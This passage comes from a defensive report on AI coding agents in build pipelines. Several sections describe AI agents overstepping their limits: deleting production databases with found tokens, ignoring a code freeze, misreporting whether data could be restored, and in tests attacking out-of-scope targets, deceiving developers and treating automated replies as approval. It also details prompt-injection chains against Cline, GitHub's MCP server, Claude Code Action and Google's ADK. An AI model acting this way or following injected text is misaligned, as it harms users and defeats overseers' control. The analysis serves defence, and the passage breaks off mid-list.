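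Secrets can also appear during a run. Wiz points out that the usual steps for logging in to a cloud provider can leave a credential in a file on the runner, where an agent in the same job may be able to read it. In Wiz's test, a model disclosed such a file because it did not identify the contents as sensitive. A survey could count workflows that combine an agent with a cloud login, but it could not measure how much damage the credential would allow. Running the agent and the login in separate jobs would prevent the agent from reading the file.

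### Exposed workflows and known attacks

The 496 exposed workflows are flaws in a particular set of files, while the 43 hidden attacks in issues and pull requests are attempts made over about a year, so the two counts are not directly comparable. The findings overlap in at least one place, OpenAI's Codex repository, where Wang and colleagues found the exposed labelling workflow and Nakibly and Babo found hidden text addressed to the labelling agent.

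The number of attacks found is low partly because the search counted only hidden text. It would miss a plausible request written in plain sight, like the request for more detailed logs in the earlier example. It also excluded attacks through commit messages, code and instruction files. The true number of attempts is therefore higher, but nobody has measured by how much.

An average over all of GitHub is also a poor guide to the risk for a particular project. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In 9 of the 43, the attacker named the target agent's tools or output fields, and so had probably read the workflow first. Maintainers of a well-known project with an exposed agent should expect attempts, while a flaw in an abandoned repository may never attract one. A proper estimate of the risk would require matching each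 exposed workflow with the text that outsiders sent to it, and neither study did this.

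## Reported attacks through pipeline agents

The surveys found hundreds of exposed workflows and a few dozen hidden attempts to exploit agents. Case reports describe what happened, or could have happened, once an attack got through. Most are demonstrations, in which researchers show, without harming users, that an attack works. In a near miss, an intruder gets in but fails to do the intended damage. The compromise of Cline in February 2026 was an actual attack that installed software on developers' computers without their consent.

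### The flaw in Cline's pipeline

Cline is the open-source coding agent whose comment workflow appeared in the GitInject tests, and its developers report five million installations. On 21 December 2025 they added another workflow, which ran Anthropic's Claude on every new issue to sort it and write a first reply. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an issue's title could start a chain of steps ending in the theft of Cline's publishing credentials. He reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and sent several reminders. After none led to a fix, he published *Clinejection* (2026) on 9 February. Cline's own account, Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), followed on 24 February and agrees with Khan about the flaw.

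Any GitHub user could start the triage agent by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. On GitHub, the agent could only read the code and edit issues, and the only valuable secret it could reach directly was the project's key for Anthropic's models. Viewed alone, the workflow did not appear able to publish software.

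The build cache connected the steps of the attack. It stores files that jobs need often, such as software libraries, so that later jobs start faster. On GitHub, all workflows that run on the main branch share a cache, and a job can write to it even if its workflow file has no caching instructions. Cline's nightly release workflow, which published a test version at about 2 a.m. UTC, loaded its libraries from this cache and held the credentials for publishing Cline.

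A job can't overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. But in November 2025 GitHub began deleting the least recently used entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeded 10 GB, rather than once a day. An intruder on the triage runner could fill the cache with junk, let GitHub delete the genuine entries, and store altered files under the same names, all in a single run.

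| Link | What was routine | Trust boundary | Control that would have cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The triage agent reads the title of a public issue | Strangers report faults this way every day | Outsider's text to the agent's instructions | Start the agent only for trusted users |
| 2. The agent installs a package that the title tells it to install | Developers install packages all the time | Text to code running on the runner | No shell access for a triage agent |
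| 3. The package's code replaces files in the shared cache | Jobs save files there for later runs | Triage job to other workflows on the main branch | A cache that triage jobs cannot write to |
| 4. The nightly release loads and runs those files | It did so every night | Cached files to a job with publishing credentials | No cache in release jobs |
| 5. The files send the credentials to an outside server | Release jobs contact outside servers to publish | Runner to the attacker | A list of permitted destinations |
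| 6. The attacker publishes a package with a stolen token | The package registry accepts any valid token | Token holder to Cline's users | No long-lived tokens, and revocation that works |

At the second step, the model could not inspect the code before it ran, because a package can run a script while it installs. The package also seemed to come from Cline's own repository, because GitHub makes a fork's commits available at the original project's address.

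Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, and told Khan that this had reduced its exposure. But the credentials for nightly releases could easily be used to publish a production release without that approval. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension issue tokens to a publisher, so a token for the nightly extension could also publish the production one. On npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used one package for both kinds of release. Khan recommended a separate publishing account and separate package names for nightly versions, which would have limited the damage to people who test those versions.

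The controls at links 2 and 4 would have disrupted Cline's work the least, because an agent that labels issues doesn't need a shell and a release without a cache takes only a few minutes longer.

### What Khan showed and what the attacker did

Khan tested the first two links in a copy of the repository, using his own key for the model. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. He did not run the later links against Cline. His evidence for them is the workflow files and a cache tool he had written, published and already used in other disclosures.

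Khan also found signs that someone else had got further. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly runs failed without any output at a clean-up step that almost never fails. His tool causes the same kind of failure when the files it has altered are incompatible with the runner. He could not tell who was responsible or whether they had entered through the triage agent.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports an earlier trace, a deleted issue from 28 January. Bargury recovered it by using an AI investigation tool to search GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. An account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation posted the issue 12 minutes after copying Cline's repository. The issue's title contained an injected instruction much like the ones in Khan's tests. About five minutes after posting, the account closed the issue and changed the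 title to make it look like a user's mistake.

Khan's article appeared 12 days after the issue, so the attacker did not need it. Khan had run his tests in a public repository, where anyone could read them from 2 January. Cline had received his report nearly four weeks before the issue arrived, and could have closed this route at any time in between by removing the workflow.

The evidence has a gap between the issue and the stolen token. Bargury could not recover some of the scripts that the attacker had stored elsewhere and later deleted, and no published log shows a credential leaving the runner. He still states with high confidence that the same account took the credentials and published the package, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done and attributes the package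 to a "third party". Khan's route is the most likely one because the issue, the failed nightly runs and the later use of the token occurred in the order expected from his chain. The link between the account and the package remains an inference.

### The token that stayed active

Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes of Khan's publication and began replacing its credentials. The team deleted the wrong npm token. They then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one.

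On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials for Cline, and he passed the warning on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all its publishing tokens. It had also checked every release since December, found no unauthorised ones, and concluded that users needed to do nothing. The check of past releases was sound as far as anyone knows, but it could not reveal a stolen token that the thief had not yet used.

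Someone used that token on 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was identical to the previous version, and the only substantive addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, whenever a developer installed Cline. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. StepSecurity, a security company, estimated that the compromised version was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft's threat researchers noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

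Rizwan fairly rates the actual impact as low, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the package contained no malicious code. But the install script could have run anything with the permissions of each developer who installed the package, so Cline's users avoided worse harm because the attacker chose not to cause it. Bargury suspects the attacker was a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point, partly because the same account had probed a New Relic test repository the day before.

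Cline has since removed cached files from every workflow that handles publishing credentials, and it now tests whether revoked credentials still work. It publishes to npm only through a short-lived identity that GitHub issues to a workflow, so an attacker would have had no stored token to use on 17 February. Each version also carries a signed record of the commit and run that produced it. These measures alone would not stop altered code inside the release job from publishing during the run, and the signed record would then correctly name Cline's own workflow. Keeping the cache out of release jobs addresses that risk.

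### Amazon Q: a near miss

In July 2025 an intruder added an instruction to Amazon Q Developer, the coding assistant of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and AWS shipped it to users. The intruder broke in through an ordinary build pipeline that involved no AI agent, and relied on Amazon Q to do damage afterwards.

AWS (2025) explains that its CodeBuild service could start a build automatically when an outsider opened a pull request. The outsider's code then ran on a machine that held the service's repository token in memory, and could extract it. This gave someone who had only proposed a change access to the project's own credentials. The token had write permission, so the intruder could commit directly to the extension's repository. The release process then included the commit automatically, and it reached users' machines.

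According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the text added to Amazon Q contained instructions to delete local files and cloud resources, including storage, virtual machines and user accounts. The assistant would have attempted this with whatever access each developer had given it. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) states that version 1.84.0 contained the tampered code but that a syntax error kept it from running. According to Johnivan's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (2025), the intruder reportedly wanted to expose weak security.

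AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also made it harder for a build to read the service's memory, but still advises customers not to build outsiders' pull requests automatically, because code in a build can access anything the build can. A read-only repository token would have stopped the commit, and reviewing every commit before release could have stopped the code from shipping. None of these controls was in place, so the incident was a near miss for customers only because the intruder made a mistake.

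Researchers later showed that some of AWS's open-source projects had the same kind of weakness, because AWS had set the filters on who could start a build too loosely. AWS replaced credentials, checked its other public repositories and found no sign in its logs that anyone else had used the flaw (AWS, 2026).

### The GitHub tool server: a demonstration

GitHub's MCP server lets an agent work with repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Milanta and Beurer-Kellner used the server to make private information public. They set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, and posted a malicious issue in the public one. The account's owner then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

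The agent read the outsider's issue and treated its text as instructions. It then opened the private repositories and wrote what it found into a pull request in the public repository. The published details included the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. Every step was within the owner's permissions, and the server worked as GitHub had designed it.

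By default, the desktop program asked the owner to confirm each tool call. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner point out that many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching. They propose limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would stop the attack even if the agent followed the malicious issue's instructions, but it would also prevent legitimate work across repositories. Their company sells a product that enforces such rules, though an access token with narrow permissions would achieve much the same.

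They argued that GitHub could not solve the problem on its server alone, and GitHub's later changes only partly address it. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began checking for passwords and keys in what agents send to public repositories, and it blocks them unless the user overrides the check. This check would not recognise private information such as a salary. In December, GitHub (2025) began stripping invisible text by default and introduced an optional Lockdown mode, which hides text in public repositories written by people without write access.

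Lockdown mode would have stopped the demonstration, because the agent could not have read the issue. But a maintainer who wants an agent to go through bug reports from strangers can't use lockdown mode for that. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a past flaw in the mode, in which the server could remember one user's access to a repository and apply it to another user, so outsiders' text might get through.

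### Comment and Control: a demonstration against three vendors

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he called Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he confirmed it, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The attacker needs no server, because GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen credentials.

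A copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster describes the Gemini case. The attacker writes an issue and adds further instructions in comments, and the agent publishes the project's API key where anyone can read it. Google paid a $1,337 reward. It is hard to block the agent from posting the key, because writing on the issue is its job. Keeping the key where the agent cannot read it would stop the attacker from getting it this way.

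GitHub had gone further than the others to protect Copilot. It filtered secrets out of the agent's environment, scanned its output for credentials and restricted its network connections, but Guan got around all three protections. The failure of the network restrictions is the least surprising, since an agent that works on GitHub must be allowed to contact GitHub.

GitHub withholds secrets from ordinary workflow runs on pull requests from forks, so not every project that used these tools was exposed to attacks by outsiders. Workflow runs triggered by issues or comments do not have this protection.

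### Claude Code Action: a demonstration

In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) describes how he bypassed the Claude Code action's check on who may start it. As in Wiz's findings, the weakness was in how the action treated bots. The check accepted any GitHub App, a type of automated account, even if an outsider had created it and nobody had installed it in the repository. The action had a second check for human users, but only in one of its two modes.

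Anthropic used the action to sort issues in its own repositories. RyotaK wrote an issue that looked like an error message, a disguise that also worked well in the CARI experiments with misleading feedback. The agent tried to fix the supposed error, read the secrets in the job's environment and copied them into the public issue. The secrets included the credentials for requesting the job's identity token. An outsider could use these credentials to pose as the workflow and get a token from Anthropic's server with permission to change the repository's code and workflows.

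RyotaK's article includes a picture of a test commit made this way. The action's own source repository ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have changed the action and reached every project that loads it. RyotaK describes this attack as possible but did not carry it out.

He also found a second route, through an example workflow that Anthropic had published and many projects had copied. It needs no app, and it joins two workflows with different permissions:

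1. An outsider opens an issue, which the triage workflow accepts from anyone. The agent reveals a token in the run's public summary, and the token can edit issues.
2. A trusted developer asks Claude for help in another issue.
3. The outsider edits the developer's issue before the agent reads it.
4. A second workflow checks the issue's author, who has write access, and passes the altered text to an agent with wider permissions.
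5. That agent gives away credentials that lead to a token for changing the code.

The decisive change comes between steps 3 and 4, when the outsider's text appears under a trusted developer's name. RyotaK does not report testing the full sequence. The timing would be tight, because the outsider would have to make the edit before the triage job ended and its token expired.

RyotaK reported the app problem on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it within four days. The example workflow took longer to fix, with several rounds of fixes and bypasses between February and April. Anthropic turned off the public summary by default, removed secrets from the environment of commands the agent runs, restricted the agent's GitHub commands, and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after it starts. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid $4,800 in total. Microsoft published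 a separate finding in the same week of June, also about secrets the action could expose while handling outside text.

RyotaK, who has reported about 50 other ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, still advises against letting just anyone start the agent, even with few permissions. A later case supports his caution. Sood reports in *Claude Code Action Bug* that version 1.0.185 of the action could start when someone labelled an issue, but it checked one event for permission and used another to decide which text was too new to include. Someone with GitHub's triage role, who may label issues but not change code, could therefore get text to the agent that the permission check had not covered. Like the edited issue, this flaw relies on a gap between the check and the agent's reading of the text.

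### Demonstrations from August 2026

At the Black Hat security conference in August, the company Novee presented flaws in the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) writes in *Black Hat 2026* that a single issue from an outsider was enough to exploit them, and that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories with default settings. Careless configuration by customers therefore can't explain the results.

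SC Media reported that hidden instructions in an issue could make Claude Code run an attacker's code on the runner, which put tokens and the repository at risk. Through a second flaw, the agent could smuggle data out in its requests to a Hugging Face repository the attacker controlled. A list of permitted destinations gives little protection against this if the project needs Hugging Face for normal work. The Gemini CLI flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

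Pillar Security published a different demonstration that month, on the repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents. The repository had some agents that only its maintainers could call and others that sorted, or triaged, contributions from the public. Pillar's researcher, acting as an outsider, submitted text that led a triage agent to send a request to a restricted agent, which trusted the triage agent's account. Refusing commands from automated accounts would have blocked that request.

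The triage runner also held a long-lived GitHub token and credentials for Google's cloud, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Google confirmed the findings and secured the repository. It declined to pay a reward for the scenario in which malicious code reaches users, because a maintainer would still have had to merge the code. Requiring a merge gives some protection against tampered code if the maintainer reads the change independently, but a thief could use the cloud credentials without any merge.

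### What the cases share

In the agent cases, the attacker started by writing text somewhere open to the public, and the agent had more access than its task required. Prompt injection alone achieved little, so each attack needed another component to extend its effect: a cache in Cline's pipeline, a public comment in Guan's attack, a second workflow in RyotaK's and a second agent in Pillar's. These components accepted input because of where it came from or whose name was on it. Khan and Rizwan both remark that the techniques in the Cline case were old but their combination was new.

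Fixes aimed at the text have not lasted well. Anthropic needed several rounds of fixes to close the ways out of one workflow, and each of GitHub's filters does not cover some text or data.

In most of the reported cases, the attack got only as far as a credential, a repository or a package registry. No report describes an outsider's text leading an agent to change a production system through a deploy role. Pillar's demonstration came close, since the agent's runner also held cloud credentials. Such attacks may be missing from the reports because they are rare, but public researchers also have little opportunity to see them, since companies usually keep their cloud accounts and deployment logs private.

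### How case reports mislead

Accounts of even the best documented case contradict each other. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. But the vulnerable workflow no longer existed by then, so whoever published the tampered package must have used a credential taken earlier. Superagent (2026), writing the day after the package appeared, treated the flaw and the package as two unrelated incidents and claimed that the full chain had worked, although Khan had run only the first part of it.

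Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* treats an estimated 4,000 downloads as a count of victims, but one developer can download a package several times, and automated builds download packages too. Grith also writes that Cline discovered its mistake with the token on 11 February, but Cline's correction shows that the token was still active six days later. All three companies sell security products and published quickly, while interest was high.

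Some entries in incident databases also describe researchers' demonstrations rather than attacks. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, gives an AI-written summary of Pillar's demonstration. The AI Incident Database's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) copies Invariant Labs' post, in which the only leaked data belonged to an account the researchers had set up. Counting such entries as attacks overstates how often attackers succeed, and the count will rise whenever more researchers start looking for flaws.

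Public reports also miss some attacks. Researchers concentrate on well-known public repositories, where a finding brings a reward or attention. A company that loses a key from a private pipeline may tell only the people affected, or may never find out. Bargury could reconstruct part of the Cline attack because an independent archive had copied the public issue before the attacker deleted it, but some of the scripts were gone. Private repositories have no such archive, so an investigation there depends on the logs the company chose to keep.

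## Reported damage without an attacker

Agents have destroyed data without anyone trying to make them do it. The best documented case is the loss of a production database at PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's founder and its hosting company both published accounts of the loss.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted the next day. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files, using a token it had found in a file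 unrelated to the task. One request to the hosting company, Railway, deleted the volume, which held production data, within nine seconds. Its backups were lost too.

| Step | What made it possible | Trust boundary | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent takes a token from an unrelated file | The token was stored on the developer's machine | Staging task to the developer's other credentials | No long-lived token where the agent can read it |
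| 2. It sends Railway a request with that token | The token covered the whole account | Developer's machine to the hosting account | A token that can only do the job it was made for |
| 3. Railway deletes the volume | Its programming interface (API) deleted volumes at once | Staging to production | A delay, or a confirmation the agent cannot give |
| 4. The backups go with it | Deleting a volume also deleted its backups | Live data to its copies | Backups that the same request cannot reach |

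Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything. He wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that the company did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious and the easiest route gave the broadest access.

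Both men have a point. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit which project or environment a program can reach, while Crane wanted limits on what it can do there. If a token for production's web addresses also allows other operations in production, a program could still use it to delete production's storage.

### What PocketOS got back

Crane wrote his post roughly 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. The newest backup he could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people were arriving to collect cars.

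Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that both Crane and Railway confirmed this. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. That figure excludes the time Crane spent waiting after he first alerted Cooper publicly, which he says he did within ten minutes of the deletion. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for about two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data.

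It is less clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab said that the company keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not customers set up their own, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups "look unavailable". Crane was right about what he could see on Saturday, but the data still existed.

Press reports differ partly because they describe different days. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes PocketOS rebuilding its records by hand, which was true on Saturday. Leib's article describes Cursor as Railway's editor, although a separate company makes it, and implies that the deletion happened on Saturday. Crane's post says it happened on Friday afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same day, 24 April.

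Other Railway customers fared worse. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, as Railway's documentation already stated.

After the PocketOS loss, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. These changes protect a volume from deletion, but not from a command that empties the database inside it. A later customer, docrocket-mad, lost data this way and cited Railway's post about PocketOS when asking for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply explained that the safeguards from the PocketOS case did not apply.

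### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane called this a written confession, and many news reports repeated it, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* warned that some of the details came from the chatbot.

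A language model explains its actions the same way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation. It can draw on the record of what it did, but it cannot reliably access the computation that led to each action. It is also likely to apologize if the user asking is angry. Its explanation may be correct, but it is not reliable evidence of why the model acted as it did.

Some of the agent's reply can be checked. Railway confirms that it received the request and that the token was on the user's machine. But neither account can confirm that the agent "guessed" anything about staging, and it may have had no expectation about environments. The reply also overstates the offence. The purpose of the rule it quotes plainly covers the deletion, but the rule's wording forbids destructive commands in Git, the program that records versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a Git command.

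### The Replit deletion

An earlier case shows that an agent's account of an incident can be badly wrong. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent of Replit, a company that lets people create and host programs in a browser. Although he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing, it deleted the production database, including records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

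Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly accepted that an agent doing development work should never have been able to delete production data. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

The product had already connected the Replit agent to production, so the agent did not have to look for a credential. Lemkin's instruction was more specific than any Crane reports giving his agent, but it did not prevent the deletion. If Lemkin had believed what the agent told him afterwards, he might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

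### The dispute over Kiro

The third case is harder to reconstruct because Amazon rejects the press account. In December 2025 a system at AWS failed, and the Financial Times later linked the failure to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried Reuters's summary of the report. According to the report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times also described a second outage involving AI tools.

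Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, "not AI as the story claims". The failure affected one service in one of 39 regions. That service, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the failure. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, the company also called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved and said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

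The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, and it does not deny in its statement that Kiro made the change. Amazon also says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". But the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, quotes the company as saying the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". These replies could both be true if the second incident was internal.

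According to the same article, employees said that AI tools were treated as an extension of the person operating them and given the same access. In both cases, the engineers made changes without the normally required approval from a second person. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer in the December case had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

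A misconfigured role explains why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent chose to delete an environment in order to change it. Gizmodo objects that although a person could have made the same mistake, an agent made it in this case. Determining whether the agent made the mistake more likely would require comparing destructive errors per thousand changes by engineers and by agents with the same access, and Amazon's statement doesn't include those figures.

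### Unrequested steps in tests

Tests can show how often damage occurs, since they also record the runs in which nothing goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published one such test on 28 September 2026. AISI asked a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to carry out a security test in a simulated environment. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters designed to block attacks, were off.

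According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack puts harmful code into software that other people rely on. The rate was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. Astra also created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It crossed the boundary between an outsider's contribution and a project's trusted code. Limiting network access to the listed targets would have kept Astra away from the project, and a maintainer who verified the code without relying on the comments could have rejected it.

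Unclear instructions account for only some of this behaviour. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

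All three models worked in the same simulation, so differences in access can't explain the gap between their results. But completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so GPT-5.5's result of zero may partly reflect a lack of ability. AISI's main reservation is that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The task was also an offensive one from the start, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often a deployment agent would attack anyone.

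OpenAI reports an apparently opposite result in its safety overview of Astra. In realistic browsing and office settings, it found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or getting around controls. Both results can be true, because a model may be more careful with someone's files and also more persistent in a hacking exercise. A team that deploys code with Astra should probably give more weight to the office result, though neither test involved a deployment role.

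AISI had already seen similar behaviour outside a simulation. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that the institute ran one security challenge 122 times with several models on 28 July 2026. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took some.

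The software developer Simon Willison found this entirely unsurprising because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model developers' cyber classifiers. His criticism of the set-up is fair, but the other 112 runs produced no such incident, so access alone did not determine what the agents did. AISI concluded that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new".

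In four incidents that Anthropic reviewed, Claude was taking security tests built by an outside partner. It had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude harmed real systems, but it was not ignoring any limit it had been given, so these incidents are weaker evidence about its judgement than AISI's are.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. Coding agents routinely post there, so a filter for dangerous actions would be unlikely to block the post. Blocking the model's write access to public repositories would have prevented it, unless the model could reach another credential.

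### Poor judgement or excessive access

People who discuss these cases tend to blame either the model or whoever gave it access. Most of the cases contain evidence for both.

| Case | Evidence of poor judgement | Access that people had given |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The agent took a token from an unrelated file and deleted storage without asking | A token for the whole account, and immediate deletion |
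| Replit | The agent changed data during a freeze | Production data open to a development agent |
| Kiro, as reported | The agent deleted an environment in order to change it | A role broader than intended, and no second approval |
| AISI's live incident | Agents targeted real people in 10 of 122 runs | Open internet access, with classifiers off |
| Anthropic's incidents | Little, since the model had been told it was offline | An accidental connection to the internet |
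| AISI's simulation | Astra sometimes attacked even after clear limits | Simulated internet targets within reach, with classifiers off |

An agent's access limits how much damage it can do, while its judgement affects how often it does any. In the PocketOS and Replit cases, narrower access would have prevented the loss whatever the model did. Better judgement would also have prevented it, but the agents would have kept the same access, so a later mistake could still have caused damage.

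This is a reason for teams to change an agent's access first. A team can inspect a token's permissions before an agent runs, but it can only estimate how the agent will behave. Replacing the model is not a dependable substitute. Crane stressed that he was using Anthropic's flagship model, with safety rules in the project's configuration. In AISI's simulation, the newest of the three OpenAI models overstepped most often.

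Restricting an agent's access cannot always prevent damage, because some jobs require dangerous permissions. An agent that replaces servers, for example, must be able to remove the old ones. If Kiro's task did require changes to a production environment, a correctly configured role might still have allowed some form of the deletion. In such cases, preventing damage depends on whether the agent, or someone checking its plan, recognises that deletion is the wrong way to make the change.

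Amazon's comparison with manual error is weakest here. Abdelwahab, whose company also had reason to blame the agent, argues that people know what production means even when an API handles it like staging, and that they usually stop and ask for help after a mistake. He writes that agents tend to continue and can make things worse. He gives no data, and engineers have deleted many production databases without an agent involved. But the PocketOS agent looked for a way around an obstacle that would have led many engineers to ask a colleague.

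### Defence when there is no hostile text

Defences that check who wrote a text or filter text from outsiders would not have helped PocketOS. The request came from the company itself, the files were its own and the token was valid, so provenance labels would have marked everything as trusted.

A monitor would have to compare the agent's actions with its task. Before the deletion at PocketOS, a staging job was using a credential from an unrelated file, and the request concerned a production volume. A program could check for both signs without assessing the agent's motives. It would raise some false alarms, because agents have good reasons to read configuration files and some staging tasks involve production.

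The check also has to be somewhere the agent cannot avoid it. Railway already had delayed deletion in its dashboard and a way to review changes before they took effect, but the agent sent its request straight to the API, where neither applied. Abdelwahab now recommends a connection for agents that offers only predefined tools and leaves no token on the machine. An agent that finds an old token in a file can still bypass this connection, so his claim that it prevents an agent from going rogue is too strong. Teams also have to find and revoke old tokens.

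Crane also concluded that written rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and Lemkin's freeze and OpenAI's ban on posting support his view. Such rules may still reduce the number of mistakes, since a company would not normally hear about the deletions they prevented. But unlike a rule in a prompt, a permission at the API still works after the agent has misunderstood the task.

AISI's automated replies also suggest that when an agent asks for permission and nobody is available to decide, the safer default is to refuse the action and leave the task unfinished. An agent that asks is behaving well, and a system that answers "use your best judgement" wastes the chance to review the action.

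Security teams also need to test agents on ordinary tasks with something broken in them, such as an expired credential in staging, and a decoy token that appears to open production. Tests that use only malicious issues and planted instruction files will never reproduce what happened at PocketOS. The team checks whether the agent stops and reports the problem or uses the token. Each task needs many runs, because an agent that oversteps in 8% of runs, about the rate in AISI's live incident, has roughly a two in three chance of getting through five runs without overstepping.

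Some mistakes will get past these safeguards, so delayed deletion and separate backups matter even without an attacker. After a loss, the team should save the agent's action log and the hosting company's request log before asking the agent anything. The logs show which credential the agent used and what it deleted. The team should ask the hosting company whether the data can be restored.

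## What approval records show

After the outage that the Financial Times linked to Kiro, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. Such a rule relies on records, which usually show that an account approved a pull request, a deployment or a command. The protection it gives depends on what each approval covers and who gave it. Two studies from October 2026 found gaps in both during ordinary development, with no attacker involved.

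### Files that an approval leaves out

A deployment workflow may be only a few lines long and leave the details to other files. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examines systems that check only the file a reviewer approved. They store the file's digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file's contents do, and compare it with the file again before the run. The main example involves a workflow that has Terraform set up cloud infrastructure:

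1. A reviewer approves the workflow, and the system stores its digest.
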